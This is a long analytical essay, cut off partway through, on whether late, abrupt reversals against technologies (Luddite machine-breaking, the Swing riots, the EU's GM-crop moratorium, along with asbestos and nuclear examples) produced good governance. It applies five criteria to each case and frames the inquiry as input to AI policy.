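# Technology backlashes in history: did late, abrupt reversals produce good governance, and what follows for AI policy?

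## What counts as a late, abrupt reversal, and how to judge one

A technology backlash is organised or widespread opposition to a technology already on sale or in use. English textile workers smashed machinery in the 1810s. Victorian parents paid fines, and some went to prison, rather than have their children vaccinated against smallpox. In the late 1990s, European shoppers and several governments turned against genetically modified (GM) crops. In 2011, Germany's parliament voted to close all the country's reactors less than four months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Europe eventually banned asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre that manufacturers and builders had relied on for about a century.

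People who work on AI policy have started to search the history of technology backlashes for precedents, because AI is also already in wide use and governments are still deciding what to restrict and when. They want to know whether a society that turns against a technology late and abruptly governs it well afterwards. The answer depends largely on what "late", "abruptly" and "well" mean.

Political scientists use "backlash" narrowly. *Conceptualising backlash politics* (Zürn and Alter, 2020) reserves the term for movements that want to return to an earlier social condition, pursue extraordinary goals with extraordinary tactics, and have entered mainstream public debate. The machine-breaking Luddites arguably qualify. Campaigners for asbestos victims do not, because they wanted compensation and a safer material rather than a return to an earlier social condition. The wider definition above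 includes both.

A reversal is a change of policy that withdraws, bans or sharply restricts a technology that governments had permitted or promoted. Opposition that changes no rule does not count. In *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem*, Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser (2014) describe a reversal as a moment when a government, company or group of countries sharply changes course and withdraws from an existing commitment. They add that ending one set of rules usually means starting another, since, for example, somebody still has to manage the nuclear waste after the last reactor closes.

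A reversal is late if it comes after wide adoption, when people, firms or infrastructure already depend on the technology. It is abrupt if a government decides on it and puts it into effect within months, with little preparation for what comes next. A reversal can be late without being abrupt. The European Union's exit from the incandescent light bulb, which Stegmaier and his co-authors studied, was late because the bulb was still the most common in European homes when the EU introduced the rule in 2009. But it was hardly abrupt. The EU phased out 100-watt bulbs first and tightened the limits in steps until September 2012, when efficient lamps were already in the shops and much of the industry was in favour. Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power comes closer to being both, though only eight of seventeen reactors closed at once and the rest had closing dates running to 2022.

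### Bans, moratoriums, phase-outs and lifted mandates

A ban forbids people to make, sell or use something. A moratorium halts new approvals or activities for a period its supporters present as limited, whether a law declares the halt or officials just stop granting approvals. A phase-out closes a technology down by a set date or in set stages. Lifting a mandate differs from all three because it removes a duty to use the technology but leaves the technology available.

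In practice, bans and phase-outs overlap. *From terminating to transforming* (Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2021) counts bans among the tools of a phase-out, alongside taxes, performance standards and the removal of subsidies. Bans can also have exceptions. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* notes that France's 1997 ban allowed temporary exemptions for white asbestos, reviewed yearly, where no safer substitute would do the job. *Killing the coal*, a study of how coal energy ends, observes that some parts of such systems stop abruptly, but most stop "incrementally and never completely".

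### Three time lags

How late a rule is depends on the date you count from. One option is the first credible scientific warning of harm, a date that the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* asked each contributor to establish. Another is wide adoption. The time since then is a rough measure of entrenchment, the growing dependence that makes a technology harder to withdraw. A third is a trigger event, meaning an accident, scandal or discovery that quickly raises public attention, whether or not it bears on the technology's real risk.

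| Case | First credible warning to binding rule | Wide adoption to binding rule | Trigger event to binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery, England | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| GM crops, European Union | No agreed date | Not widely grown | 1996 to 1999: 3 years |
| Reactors, Germany | 1957 to 2002: 45 years; to 2011: 54 years | About 1985 to 2002: 17 years; to 2011: 26 years | March to August 2011: 5 months |
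| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 to 1931: 33 years; to 1999: 101 years | About 1900 to 1931: 31 years; to 1999: 99 years | 1982 to 1984: 2 years; to 1999: 17 years |
| Smallpox vaccination, England | No agreed date | 1853 to 1898: 45 years | 1885 to 1898: 13 years |

Every entry rests on a disputable choice. Reactors and GM crops needed licences from the outset, so their end point is the decision to stop. In the German row, 1957 marks a US government study of the possible effects of a large reactor accident, 2002 the first phase-out law, and 2011 the law that followed Fukushima. The GM row runs from the "mad cow" crisis, which had nothing to do with genetic modification, to the announcement by several governments that they would block new approvals. They did so in practice but never passed a statute requiring it. For vaccination, the dates mark the act that made it compulsory for infants, a mass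 demonstration in Leicester, and the act that let objecting parents opt out.

The lag in the asbestos row depends heavily on which rule marks its end. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers. Dust regulations followed in 1931, a lag of 33 years, but they covered only part of the manufacturing process and, according to Gee and Greenberg, led to two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. If the ban was the first rule that really bound the industry, the lag is a century.

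The right-hand column may make trigger events look more powerful than they are. In 1982 British television showed a documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, who had worked at an asbestos plant for a few months. The government responded by carrying out recommendations that an official inquiry had made in 1979, and it added a licensing scheme in 1984. So the film sped up a policy that was already partly written. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, raises the same doubt about nuclear power. Its opponents constantly cite Fukushima, but that could be because the accident turned them against reactors or because they already opposed reactors and found it a memorable example.

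The label "late, abrupt reversal" fits some of these cases better than others. The Luddites did not bring about a reversal, and Parliament responded to them in 1812 by making frame-breaking a capital crime. Europe stopped GM crops before most of its farmers had grown any, which makes that reversal early. Opponents of vaccination in England got the mandate changed, but the vaccine remained in use. Germany in 2011 returned to a nuclear phase-out that it had legislated in 2002 and loosened only in late 2010, so it reversed a policy less than a year old. The British asbestos ban came very late but was not abrupt.

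### Five tests

The European Environment Agency describes regulation as a balance between restricting innovation too much and permitting hazards too freely. Judging a rule against that balance requires several criteria. In *Designing for Policy Success*, Compton, Luetjens and 't Hart assess policies by their results, process, political support and endurance, and warn that a policy can do well on one of these and badly on another, as when a popular policy is ineffective. Official guidance on the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm can justify restriction before the evidence is conclusive, supplies further criteria. The five tests used here to judge reversals draw on both sources.

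*Net harm prevented* is the harm that the old technology would have gone on doing, minus the harm its replacement does and any benefits lost in the switch. A rule should leave people better off once all of these are counted. Rinscheid and his co-authors point out that Britain's exit from coal left natural gas in wide use, and that bans on DDT coincided with large growth in the production and use of pesticides overall. The switch away from asbestos seems to have gone better. Gee and Greenberg judge mineral wool and glass fibre to be much less hazardous than asbestos, but warn that any substitute with the same long, thin, durable fibres would probably cause cancer too.

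A decision passes the test of *fit with the evidence* if it made sense given what people knew, or could readily have found out, when they took it. The outcome alone can't settle this, because a government can prevent a great deal of harm by luck. The evidence need not be certain. In 1854 John Snow, a London physician, recommended taking the handle off a water pump during a cholera outbreak. Nearly all of the 83 people who had died nearby in six days had drunk from it. Most medical opinion held that cholera travelled through the air, and thirty years passed before Robert Koch identified the organism responsible. Acting on Snow's advice still made sense, because a mistake would have annoyed some residents, whereas ignoring him if he was right would have led to more deaths.

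The European Commission's *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000) sets out a procedure for this kind of reasoning. It says officials should start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, identify the uncertainty at each stage, and compare the costs of acting with the costs of not acting. Under the guidelines, a total ban is sometimes the only possible response but can also be disproportionate.

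A rule is *durable* if it survives changes of government, prices, evidence and public mood. Compton and her co-authors include durability in their definition of success, which requires a policy to sustain its performance for a considerable period as circumstances change. Sweden's nuclear phase-out fails this test, whatever its merits, because the country later abandoned it.

*Ability to correct a mistake.* Durability is good only in a sound rule, because a mistaken rule does more damage the longer it lasts. The Commission's guidelines therefore call for periodic review as new data arrive. But a restriction can prevent people from gathering the evidence that would overturn it. Korzekwa gives the example of geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, where critics object that nobody has shown it to be safe, and their opposition has stopped the small experiments that might show whether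 it is. Regulators also have an incentive to keep restrictions, because they take the blame when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well.

*Legitimacy* concerns who took part in the decision, whether the losers accept how it was made, and who pays. The Commission calls for a transparent procedure that involves all interested parties as early as possible. Costs fall on someone even when governments do nothing. Profits at Turner Brothers, a British asbestos manufacturer, peaked at almost £9 million a year in 1965. Gee and Greenberg describe the compensation arrangements at the time as largely unchanged since the 1930s. These included £1 a week for the widows of workers with the lung disease asbestosis.

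We don't yet know how much legitimacy contributes to the other four. Compton and her co-authors compared 33 policies and found "compelling evidence" that inclusive decision-making is pivotal, though not sufficient. But they chose all 33 as successes, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how often an inclusive process ends in failure.

### Missing cases and the need for a counterfactual

Most writing on reversals has some version of this selection problem. The 14 case studies in *Late lessons from early warnings* are all false negatives, hazards that governments once regarded as harmless. Its editors also looked for false positives, precautions that proved unnecessary, and asked industry representatives to submit some, but found none they considered suitable. A reader who knew only that volume would conclude that regulators err only by waiting. Many of the contributors also took part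 in the events they described; Greenberg, for example, helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases.

In a sequel, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 alleged cases of needless regulation and accepted a case only if authorities had acted and later science showed with "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases met this high standard: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and maize blight. Roughly a third of the 88 involved real risks, and in another third the evidence was unsettled.

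In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the criteria used in an earlier publication of the same count could have hidden false positives, because they classed risks as real on the basis of ambiguous statistical associations or deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The objection has merit, and even a perfect sorting of the 88 cases would not give an error rate, because the list came from critics' complaints and not from a sample of precautionary rules. The four cases do show that false alarms happen and that responding to them can kill people, since the swine flu response caused some deaths.

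The count also leaves out alarms that no regulator acted on, such as the claimed link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. This is a serious omission for a study of backlashes, because opposition that frightens people for a few years and then fades may do harm or good without producing a rule.

Researchers interested in AI have started from the outcome, collecting cases in which people held a technology back. Korzekwa's cases come from a project that looks for technologies people held back from despite strong incentives to proceed. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* lists more, from biological weapons to the genetic modification of humans, but concedes that most technologies never face a ban. Maas has assembled about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need checking. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022)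 stresses how often contemporaries thought such technologies were inevitable. Such lists can refute the claim that nobody ever stops a technology, but they can't be used to estimate how often attempts to stop one succeed without a matching list of failures.

Quiet successes are overlooked for the simpler reason that an effective rule prevents the disaster that would have made it famous. Compton and 't Hart remark in *Forget blunders* that most public programmes do not perform badly, despite the impression the news gives. Slides from CHE (2013), an environmental health network, cite a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Nobody can identify the people who were spared, because the estimate compares what happened with a world in which governments did not act.

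Such a comparison is a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened under a different decision, and each of the five cases needs one. For example, the Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims and costs of 67 billion guilders between 1969 and 2030. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands, cited by Gee and Greenberg, estimated that a ban in 1965, when scientists already widely accepted the evidence on mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of those people and saved 41 billion guilders. Greenpeace was not a neutral party, and the estimate depends on substitutes having been available in 1965. On these figures, even the earlier ban would have left more than 18,000 victims because of latency, the time between exposure and disease, which averages about 40 years for mesothelioma. Deaths that keep rising after a ban therefore don't show that the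 ban has failed.

The choice of baseline can determine the verdict on a reversal before anyone looks at the evidence. In Germany in 2011, the realistic alternatives were the 2002 timetable for closing its reactors and the longer one of 2010. Running the reactors indefinitely is a poor comparison because no law then in force provided for it. For English vaccination, the relevant comparison is the number of children who would have been vaccinated after 1898 because of continued prosecutions, which historians can only estimate.

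## The Luddites: why machine-breaking did not stop the machines

The Luddites, who broke textile machinery between 1811 and 1816, signed their threats with the name of Ned Ludd, a legendary apprentice who had supposedly smashed a knitting frame with a hammer. The law changed abruptly against them around this time. Parliament repealed old rules that textile workers regarded as their protection, completing the repeal in the woollen trade two years before the machine-breaking began.

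### Three trades and their machines

The attacks started among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall 2006) shows that they had little objection to machines as such. Knitters made stockings on frames that most of them rented, and merchants called hosiers paid them by the piece. Piece rates were falling, and speculators had bought frames to rent out, which drew more people into the trade. Knitters had long used one machine, the "wide frame", to make other goods without complaint, but some hosiers now used it to make flat cloth for cheap stockings with a seam up the back. Women and apprentices could run the frame with little training. The knitters considered these stockings, called "cut-ups", a fraud on the customer. They cited a charter from Charles II that, as they read it, allowed only stockings knitted whole and permitted the destruction of frames that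 made anything else.

They chose their targets accordingly. Early in 1811, men in the village of Arnold removed the jack-wires from the frames they objected to, which stopped the machines without wrecking them. The hosiers would not compromise, and on 11 March a crowd broke fifty frames. Two weeks later a meeting of hosiers recommended a return to the old prices, and there was peace through the summer. When it broke down in November, raiders at Bulwell smashed all the wide frames in one hosier's house but left the standard ones alone.

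In Yorkshire, the Luddites objected to the machines themselves. Croppers were skilled men who finished woollen cloth by raising the nap and trimming it with heavy hand shears. The gig mill raised the nap mechanically, and the shearing frame trimmed it. According to William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, employers who installed shearing frames could dispense with some of their men. The croppers began breaking the frames in February 1812. In Lancashire and Cheshire, cotton weavers attacked factories that housed steam-powered looms, amid food riots and radical politics. On 24 April 1812, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 of these looms.

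All three trades were in a slump. The economic war with Napoleon had closed the American market to British manufacturers, and poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 pushed up the price of food.

### How the old rules went

Tudor statutes required a seven-year apprenticeship, limited the number of looms a master could keep in one building and banned gig mills. When workers tried to have these laws enforced, employers petitioned Parliament to repeal them. Parliament suspended the woollen rules in 1803, kept renewing the suspension, and in June 1809 repealed 32 acts and parts of six more. In 1813 it abolished magistrates' power to set wages, and in 1814 it abolished the general apprenticeship requirement.

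Many of these rules had gone unenforced for years. One employer, whose evidence *The Industrial Revolution* reproduces, told Parliament that enforcing the apprenticeship law would put nine-tenths of his trade's workmen out of a job. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but even the cloth halls at Leeds, whose weavers wanted to keep the law, had let apprenticeships shrink from seven years to five. Strict enforcement would itself have been a late and abrupt reversal. The chairman of a later committee on apprenticeship first favoured repeal and changed his mind after hearing the evidence, but Parliament repealed the law anyway.

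The small clothiers of Yorkshire, who made cloth at home with their families and a few employees, had warned that factories would turn them into wage labourers. The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) found that the factories made no more than 8,000 pieces of cloth a year, while Yorkshire as a whole had made 300,237 pieces of broadcloth in 1805. Domestic production had grown by about 100,000 broad pieces since 1792. The committee therefore called the fear "wholly without foundation", though it added "at present at least". Its count was careful, but a share below 3 per cent was weak evidence of where the new system was heading, and over the following decades the factories did displace the domestic clothiers. A better forecast would probably have made no difference, because the committee also said that, even if merchants had been planning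 to set up factories, it would not follow that the law should stop them.

### The hanging bill and the knitters' bill

An act of 1788 already punished frame-breaking with up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, but no prosecutor had ever used it successfully. In February 1812 the government asked for the death penalty. One minister argued that peace would be "cheaply purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives". George Coldham, the town clerk of Nottingham, warned that the change would backfire because his informers would not give evidence that might get a neighbour hanged. *The Frame Breaking Act* was also carelessly drafted, and covered anyone who entered a house or shop by force intending to cut knitted goods. According to a protest in the journals of the House of Lords, the drafters had copied this wording from a statute that was never meant to carry the death penalty.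 The Act became law in March.

Soldiers had more effect than the statute. By May, Randall reports, General Maitland commanded some 7,000 men around Manchester, and two other generals had nearly 6,000 more in the Midlands and Yorkshire. One estimate of the total, including the local militia, is 35,000. Troops and armed owners could defend the large mills but not hundreds of village workshops. In April, William Cartwright and soldiers drove off an assault on his fortified mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire, and two of the attackers died of their wounds. Some croppers then assassinated another mill owner, William Horsfall. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men, three of them for his murder.

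The framework knitters had meanwhile asked Parliament for a bill against "frauds and abuses" in their trade. Their leader, Gravenor Henson, helped collect more than 10,000 signatures for it within days. *The second Parliamentary report into the Framework-knitters petitions is released* (2012), a post on the history blog Luddite Bicentenary, reprints the conclusions of the select committee that examined the bill. The committee agreed that workers suffered unfair deductions from their pay, but said trade should as far as possible "find its own level". It cut clauses on hosiery and kept rules for the lace trade. It also described the bill as an experiment and recommended that it expire early in 1815 unless Parliament renewed it.

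The Lords rejected even this version in an afternoon, on 24 July 1812. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reproduces the debate, in which all four speakers opposed the bill. The Earl of Lauderdale argued that a minimum wage would lead masters to dismiss workers whenever trade was slack, and that banning cheap goods would force customers to buy expensive ones. Both points deserved an answer, but nobody in the chamber gave one. Lauderdale and the Earl of Liverpool, by now prime minister, disagreed about how to punish frame-breakers but agreed that Parliament should not regulate the trade. Liverpool had urged the Lords to pass the hanging bill in February, while Lauderdale had signed the protest against the death penalty in March. In the July debate, Liverpool recommended "laisser faire".

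### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Unlike the records of 1811 and 1812, those of the Swing riots of 1830 allow a good statistical test of whether machines caused the unrest, as opposed to hunger or politics. Farm labourers across southern and eastern England burned hayricks and smashed threshing machines in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing". Threshing, which separates grain from chaff, had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold.

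In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) located the machines by searching 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements and reading contemporary farming surveys. They then matched the machines to riots in 9,674 parishes between 1830 and 1832. Riots occurred in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent of parishes with one. After controls for population density, occupations and distance from the first riot, each additional machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

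That correlation might mislead if, for instance, farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. So the two economists used differences in soil, which didn't depend on the labourers' mood, to estimate the machines' effect. Early machines threshed only wheat profitably, and farmers grew less wheat on Britain's heavy clay. A parish with entirely heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with no heavy soil. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives an estimate of 6.4 riots per machine. This estimate is valid only if soil affected rioting solely through the machines. Heavy soil had no significant relationship with unrest before 1830, which supports that assumption, although there was much less unrest then to compare.

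The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too high, because newspaper advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. If advertisements covered about one in nine machines everywhere, the true effect would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

The link between machines and riots was weaker where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, it was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to graze a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, because the soil method lacked the statistical power to confirm them. The pattern fits the Luddite years, when the trade was depressed and displaced croppers had few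 other jobs to turn to.

### Did the violence slow adoption?

Machine-breaking did stop machines in the short run. Randall thinks fear of retaliation was one reason Yorkshire employers had been slow to install shearing frames before 1812. By early April of that year, most of the small masters who had bought the frames had either dismantled them or seen them smashed. After two days of attacks, a firm at Middleton in Lancashire announced that it would stop using its power looms.

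The effect of machine-breaking soon wore off. In an 1817 petition cited in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), croppers reported that the number of gig mills in Yorkshire had risen from 5 to 72 since 1806, and the number of mechanically worked shears from 100 to 1,462. They also reported that of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only part-time work. The petitioners had reason to exaggerate, but the use of machines was clearly growing. Edward Baines's history of the cotton industry (1835) put the number of power looms in Britain at 2,400 in 1813 and 100,000 twenty years later. Attacks could also drive machine production elsewhere without ending it. After raiders broke more than fifty lace frames at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough in 1816, he moved the business to Devon.

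Threshing machines may be the exception. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale, which would make the farm labourers the most successful machine-breakers of the century. Farmers had less to lose by giving way, since labour was cheap in winter and they paid taxes to support the unemployed. Caprettini and Voth offer only anecdotes on whether fear of riots kept farmers from buying machines in the first place. One concerns an Oxfordshire farmer who had his fields dug by spade because he had so many labourers to employ.

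### What the historians disagree about

Hobsbawm's essay *The Machine Breakers* (1952) described such attacks as "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters scattered over dozens of villages found it hard to strike, but they could easily damage a hosier's property. The description fits the Nottinghamshire attacks well, since the breakers spared frames that made proper goods at proper prices, and in November 1811 some hosiers raised the rate for black silk stockings by sixpence a pair. It fits Yorkshire less well, because the croppers wanted the shearing frames gone and had little to offer in exchange.

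Thompson argued that Luddism arose mainly because Parliament was abolishing the old paternalist laws and imposing free-market economics against the will of working people. This explains the timing, the knitters' faith in a royal charter, and the support of people whose own jobs were safe. For example, neither of the men who died after the assault on Rawfolds worked in the woollen trade. Thompson also believed that the movement came close to revolution, but the evidence for this is thinner. Later research by John Dinwiddy, which Randall endorses, found that industrial protest merged with radical politics in the north but found no sign of this in the East Midlands.

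Economic historians of growth have tended to see the Luddites' defeat as necessary for growth. Joel Mokyr, in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), and Carl Benedikt Frey, in *The Technology Trap* (2019), note that earlier rulers often blocked labour-saving inventions for fear of unrest, whereas the British government sided with the innovators. Frey accepts that the workers who resisted were right about their own prospects, since wages lagged behind output for decades. This account helps explain the government's use of troops and Liverpool's speech. But it doesn't show that growth required so complete a defeat, since the knitters' bill would not have restricted the power loom or the shearing frame.

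Writing with today's technology companies in mind, the journalist Brian Merchant defends the Luddites in *Blood in the Machine* (2023) as opponents of exploitation rather than of technology. He is largely right about Nottinghamshire. But a letter to a Stockport manufacturer in April 1812 vowed to destroy steam looms, "Let Who Will be the Owners".

The slow arrival of factory legislation suggests that protection does not follow naturally from the adoption of machines. Parliament limited the working hours of pauper apprentices in 1802 and of other children in cotton mills in 1819, but hardly anyone enforced these acts until another created professional inspectors in 1833, 22 years after the attacks at Arnold. Thompson's reading fits the delay best. A Parliament committed to free bargaining would make exceptions only for people it thought incapable of bargaining, which in practice meant children.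 Rioting may have helped indirectly. Caprettini and Voth credit the Swing riots with bringing about institutional reform, and the first Parliament elected under the Reform Act of 1832 passed the 1833 law. The connection is loose, because campaigners against child labour had already been at work for years. The Factory Acts also did nothing about piece rates, shoddy goods or displaced adults. Minimum pay came only with the Trade Boards Act of 1909, which first covered four trades, including the finishing of machine-made lace.

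### The five tests

Parliament's policy was durable. Its refusal to regulate adult wages lasted almost a century, though the Frame Breaking Act itself was no longer in force by the end of 1813. Net harm is much harder to judge. Cheap cloth benefited millions of people, while croppers and hand-loom weavers lost their livelihoods without compensation, and there is no reliable estimate of how the gains compare with the losses. The policy should be judged against the realistic alternative in July 1812, which was a modest set of rules for the lace trade, rather than against a Britain without machines.

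Those rules would have lapsed in early 1815 unless Parliament chose to keep them. Lauderdale's predictions about wages and prices were plausible but untested, and a trial of two and a half years would have tested at least some of them at little risk. Rejecting the rules therefore looks worst when judged on fit with the evidence and on the ability to correct a mistake.

The policy failed badly on legitimacy. Most textile workers had no vote, and trade unions were illegal until 1824. The hosiers, by contrast, sat with Nottingham's leading officials on a secret committee against the Luddites, and Coldham, the town clerk, was also secretary of the hosiers' association. The workers were organised, as the 10,000 signatures show, and many hosiers showed goodwill by agreeing twice in 1811 to pay better prices. Both agreements collapsed because other hosiers kept undercutting them and nobody had the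 power to make those firms comply.

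## How Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops

Breeders make a GM crop by inserting genetic material, usually from another species, into a plant's DNA. Some maize carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes the plant produce a protein poisonous to caterpillars. Other crops carry a gene that lets them survive a weedkiller, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Nearly all the GM crops that the European Union approved in the 1990s had at least one of these traits.

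Unlike the Luddites, opponents of GM crops succeeded, and within about three years. They had no accident with a GM crop to point to, which is one reason campaigners for a pause in AI development have studied the case. The opponents of GM crops also didn't need a new law, because the EU's procedure let a minority of governments hold up approvals.

### Tomato purée, soybeans and mad cow disease

Directive 90/220, adopted in 1990, required companies to get approval before releasing a GM organism. An approval was valid in every member state. The first, in 1994, was for a herbicide-resistant tobacco, according to *The interplay between societal concerns and the regulatory frame on GM crops* (Devos, Reheul and colleagues, 2006). By October 1998, 18 plant varieties had been approved, according to a Reuters chronology reposted in GMWatch's *Commission approves Syngenta's maize* (2004).

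GM food met little resistance at first. In February 1996, British supermarkets began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The cans were clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and in many shops they outsold it.

On 20 March 1996, the British government, which had insisted for years that beef was safe, announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow" disease, had probably spread to people. Two weeks later the EU approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had made resistant to its own weedkiller. Officials saw no safety reason to require a label. American exporters mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, and manufacturers used soya in a large share of processed food, so shoppers could not avoid the GM beans as they could the tomato purée. Campaigners blockaded shipments later that year.

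Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey, found that opposition to GM food rose between late 1996 and late 1999 from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece, and from a third to just over half in Britain. The first survey took place seven months after the BSE announcement, so it can't show the immediate effect of the news. The second came after governments had acted in June 1999, so part of the increase may have followed the halt in approvals rather than caused it.

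### National bans and supermarket withdrawals

In January 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a Bt maize called Bt176, although only one of the fifteen member states, France, had voted for it. Within weeks Austria and Luxembourg banned it under a safeguard clause, which let a government provisionally restrict an approved product on its own territory if it had reason to think the product dangerous. The EU's top scientific committee found no new evidence to support Austria's bans on two kinds of maize, but the environment commissioner was in no hurry to sue, as Mann (1999) reported for Reuters.

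France, which had sponsored Bt176, also reversed its position on other crops. In July 1998, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced a two-year moratorium on plants such as oilseed rape that can cross with wild relatives (quoted in Emmott, *Towards a Meaningful Moratorium on GMOs*). France also refused to issue the final consent for two kinds of GM oilseed rape that the EU had already approved. In Britain, the industry promised that October not to introduce any insect-resistant crops for three years.

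Supermarkets acted faster than most governments. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, took GM ingredients out of its own-brand products in 1998, and the other large British chains followed or promised to follow within about a year. The last can of GM tomato purée left the shelves in June 1999. A chain that kept GM ingredients would have risked losing customers for almost no saving, because GM soya was easier for American farmers to grow but made a ready meal hardly any cheaper. Even if governments had gone on approving crops, companies would have struggled to sell the food in Europe.

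### How five governments blocked approvals

A company applied first to the government of one member state. If that government was satisfied, the Commission sent the application to the other member states, which had 60 days to object. If none did, the first government gave its consent. If any objected, the Commission drafted a decision and a committee of national officials voted on it. If the committee did not approve the draft, ministers voted on it in the Council. Approval at either stage needed a qualified majority, which in 1999 meant 62 of 87 votes, with large countries holding more votes than small ones.

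Environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. Seven other governments signed a softer statement, promising to authorise nothing until it had been shown not to harm health or the environment. Both texts appear in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a document from the Danish parliament's EU committee, Europaudvalget.

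| Position in June 1999 | Member states | Council votes |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend new approvals | Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg | 30 |
| Approve only what is demonstrably harmless | Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | 39 |
| Signed neither statement | Britain, Ireland, Portugal | 18 |

With those five opposed, the other ten governments together had only 57 votes, five short of a qualified majority. Most of the ten were not enthusiastic either.

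Legally, this still wasn't enough to stop an approval. If ministers failed to act within three months, the directive required the Commission to adopt its own draft, as it had done with Bt176. This time the Commission held back. Its position was weak because all the commissioners had resigned in March over a report on fraud and mismanagement and were serving as caretakers. According to BioWorld, a trade newspaper, the Commission wrote to France that it had a legal obligation to keep processing applications. But a Commission spokesman told The Independent that the declaration would merely underline current practice, since there was no sufficient majority for new products. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) noted that the EU had approved no GM crop since April 1998.

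Ministers rejected calls for a formal moratorium. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOs* (1999) quotes the German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, as saying that the result would be "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that". The existing directive required governments to process applications, and they would have had to amend the directive to suspend that duty openly.

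Crops approved before the halt stayed legal, so Spanish farmers kept growing Bt maize and European livestock kept eating American soya. Oils from several kinds of GM rapeseed and cotton still reached the market between 1999 and 2002 through a simplified procedure for foods that regulators considered equivalent to ordinary ones.

### What the evidence supported

Two alarming results had received wide publicity by the time ministers met. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a scientist in Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the experiment and found it too flawed to support any conclusion. In May 1999 John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University reported that monarch butterfly caterpillars were more likely to die if they ate leaves dusted with Bt maize pollen. This result was sound, but American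 field studies published in 2001 found that caterpillars outdoors were rarely exposed to enough pollen from the main Bt varieties to be at risk. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that GM foods on the market were as safe to eat as conventional ones.

Governments had better grounds for worrying about farmland wildlife. Under the 1990 directive, regulators generally treated the weedkillers used on GM crops as a matter of farming practice and left their effects on wildlife out of the assessment, as Devos and colleagues explain. Britain began the Farm Scale Evaluations in 1999 to measure these effects. Researchers split more than 200 fields between herbicide-tolerant GM crops and conventional ones. Weeds and their seeds, which feed insects and birds, were scarcer in GM beet and oilseed rape than in the conventional halves, but more plentiful in GM maize. The maize result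 depended partly on farmers spraying the conventional maize with atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw. Whether a farmer grew maize or oilseed rape could matter more for wildlife than whether the seed was GM.

The five governments' suspension, which covered both planting and new imports, therefore fit the evidence only in part. Delaying the planting of herbicide-tolerant crops made sense while such trials were under way. The case for blocking new imports of food and animal feed was much weaker, since imported beans that aren't planted can do little harm to European farmland. Britain, which had signed neither statement, ran the most informative trials while its industry voluntarily delayed commercial planting.

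### Repairing the rules

The declaration was meant to bring stricter rules as well as delay. At the same meeting, ministers agreed on the outline of a new directive, as the British environment minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1999). Under the resulting Directive 2001/18, regulators had to consider indirect, delayed and cumulative effects, consult the public and require monitoring after approval. Approvals had to be renewed after at most ten years, which gave regulators a regular chance to correct mistakes.

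Meanwhile, the five governments' demands grew. Their 1999 declaration had mentioned rules on labelling and tracing, but BioWorld later reported that they were also insisting on rules about liability for environmental damage. It also reported that ministers again refused to restart approvals in October 2001, although the Commission had already proposed labelling and tracing rules.

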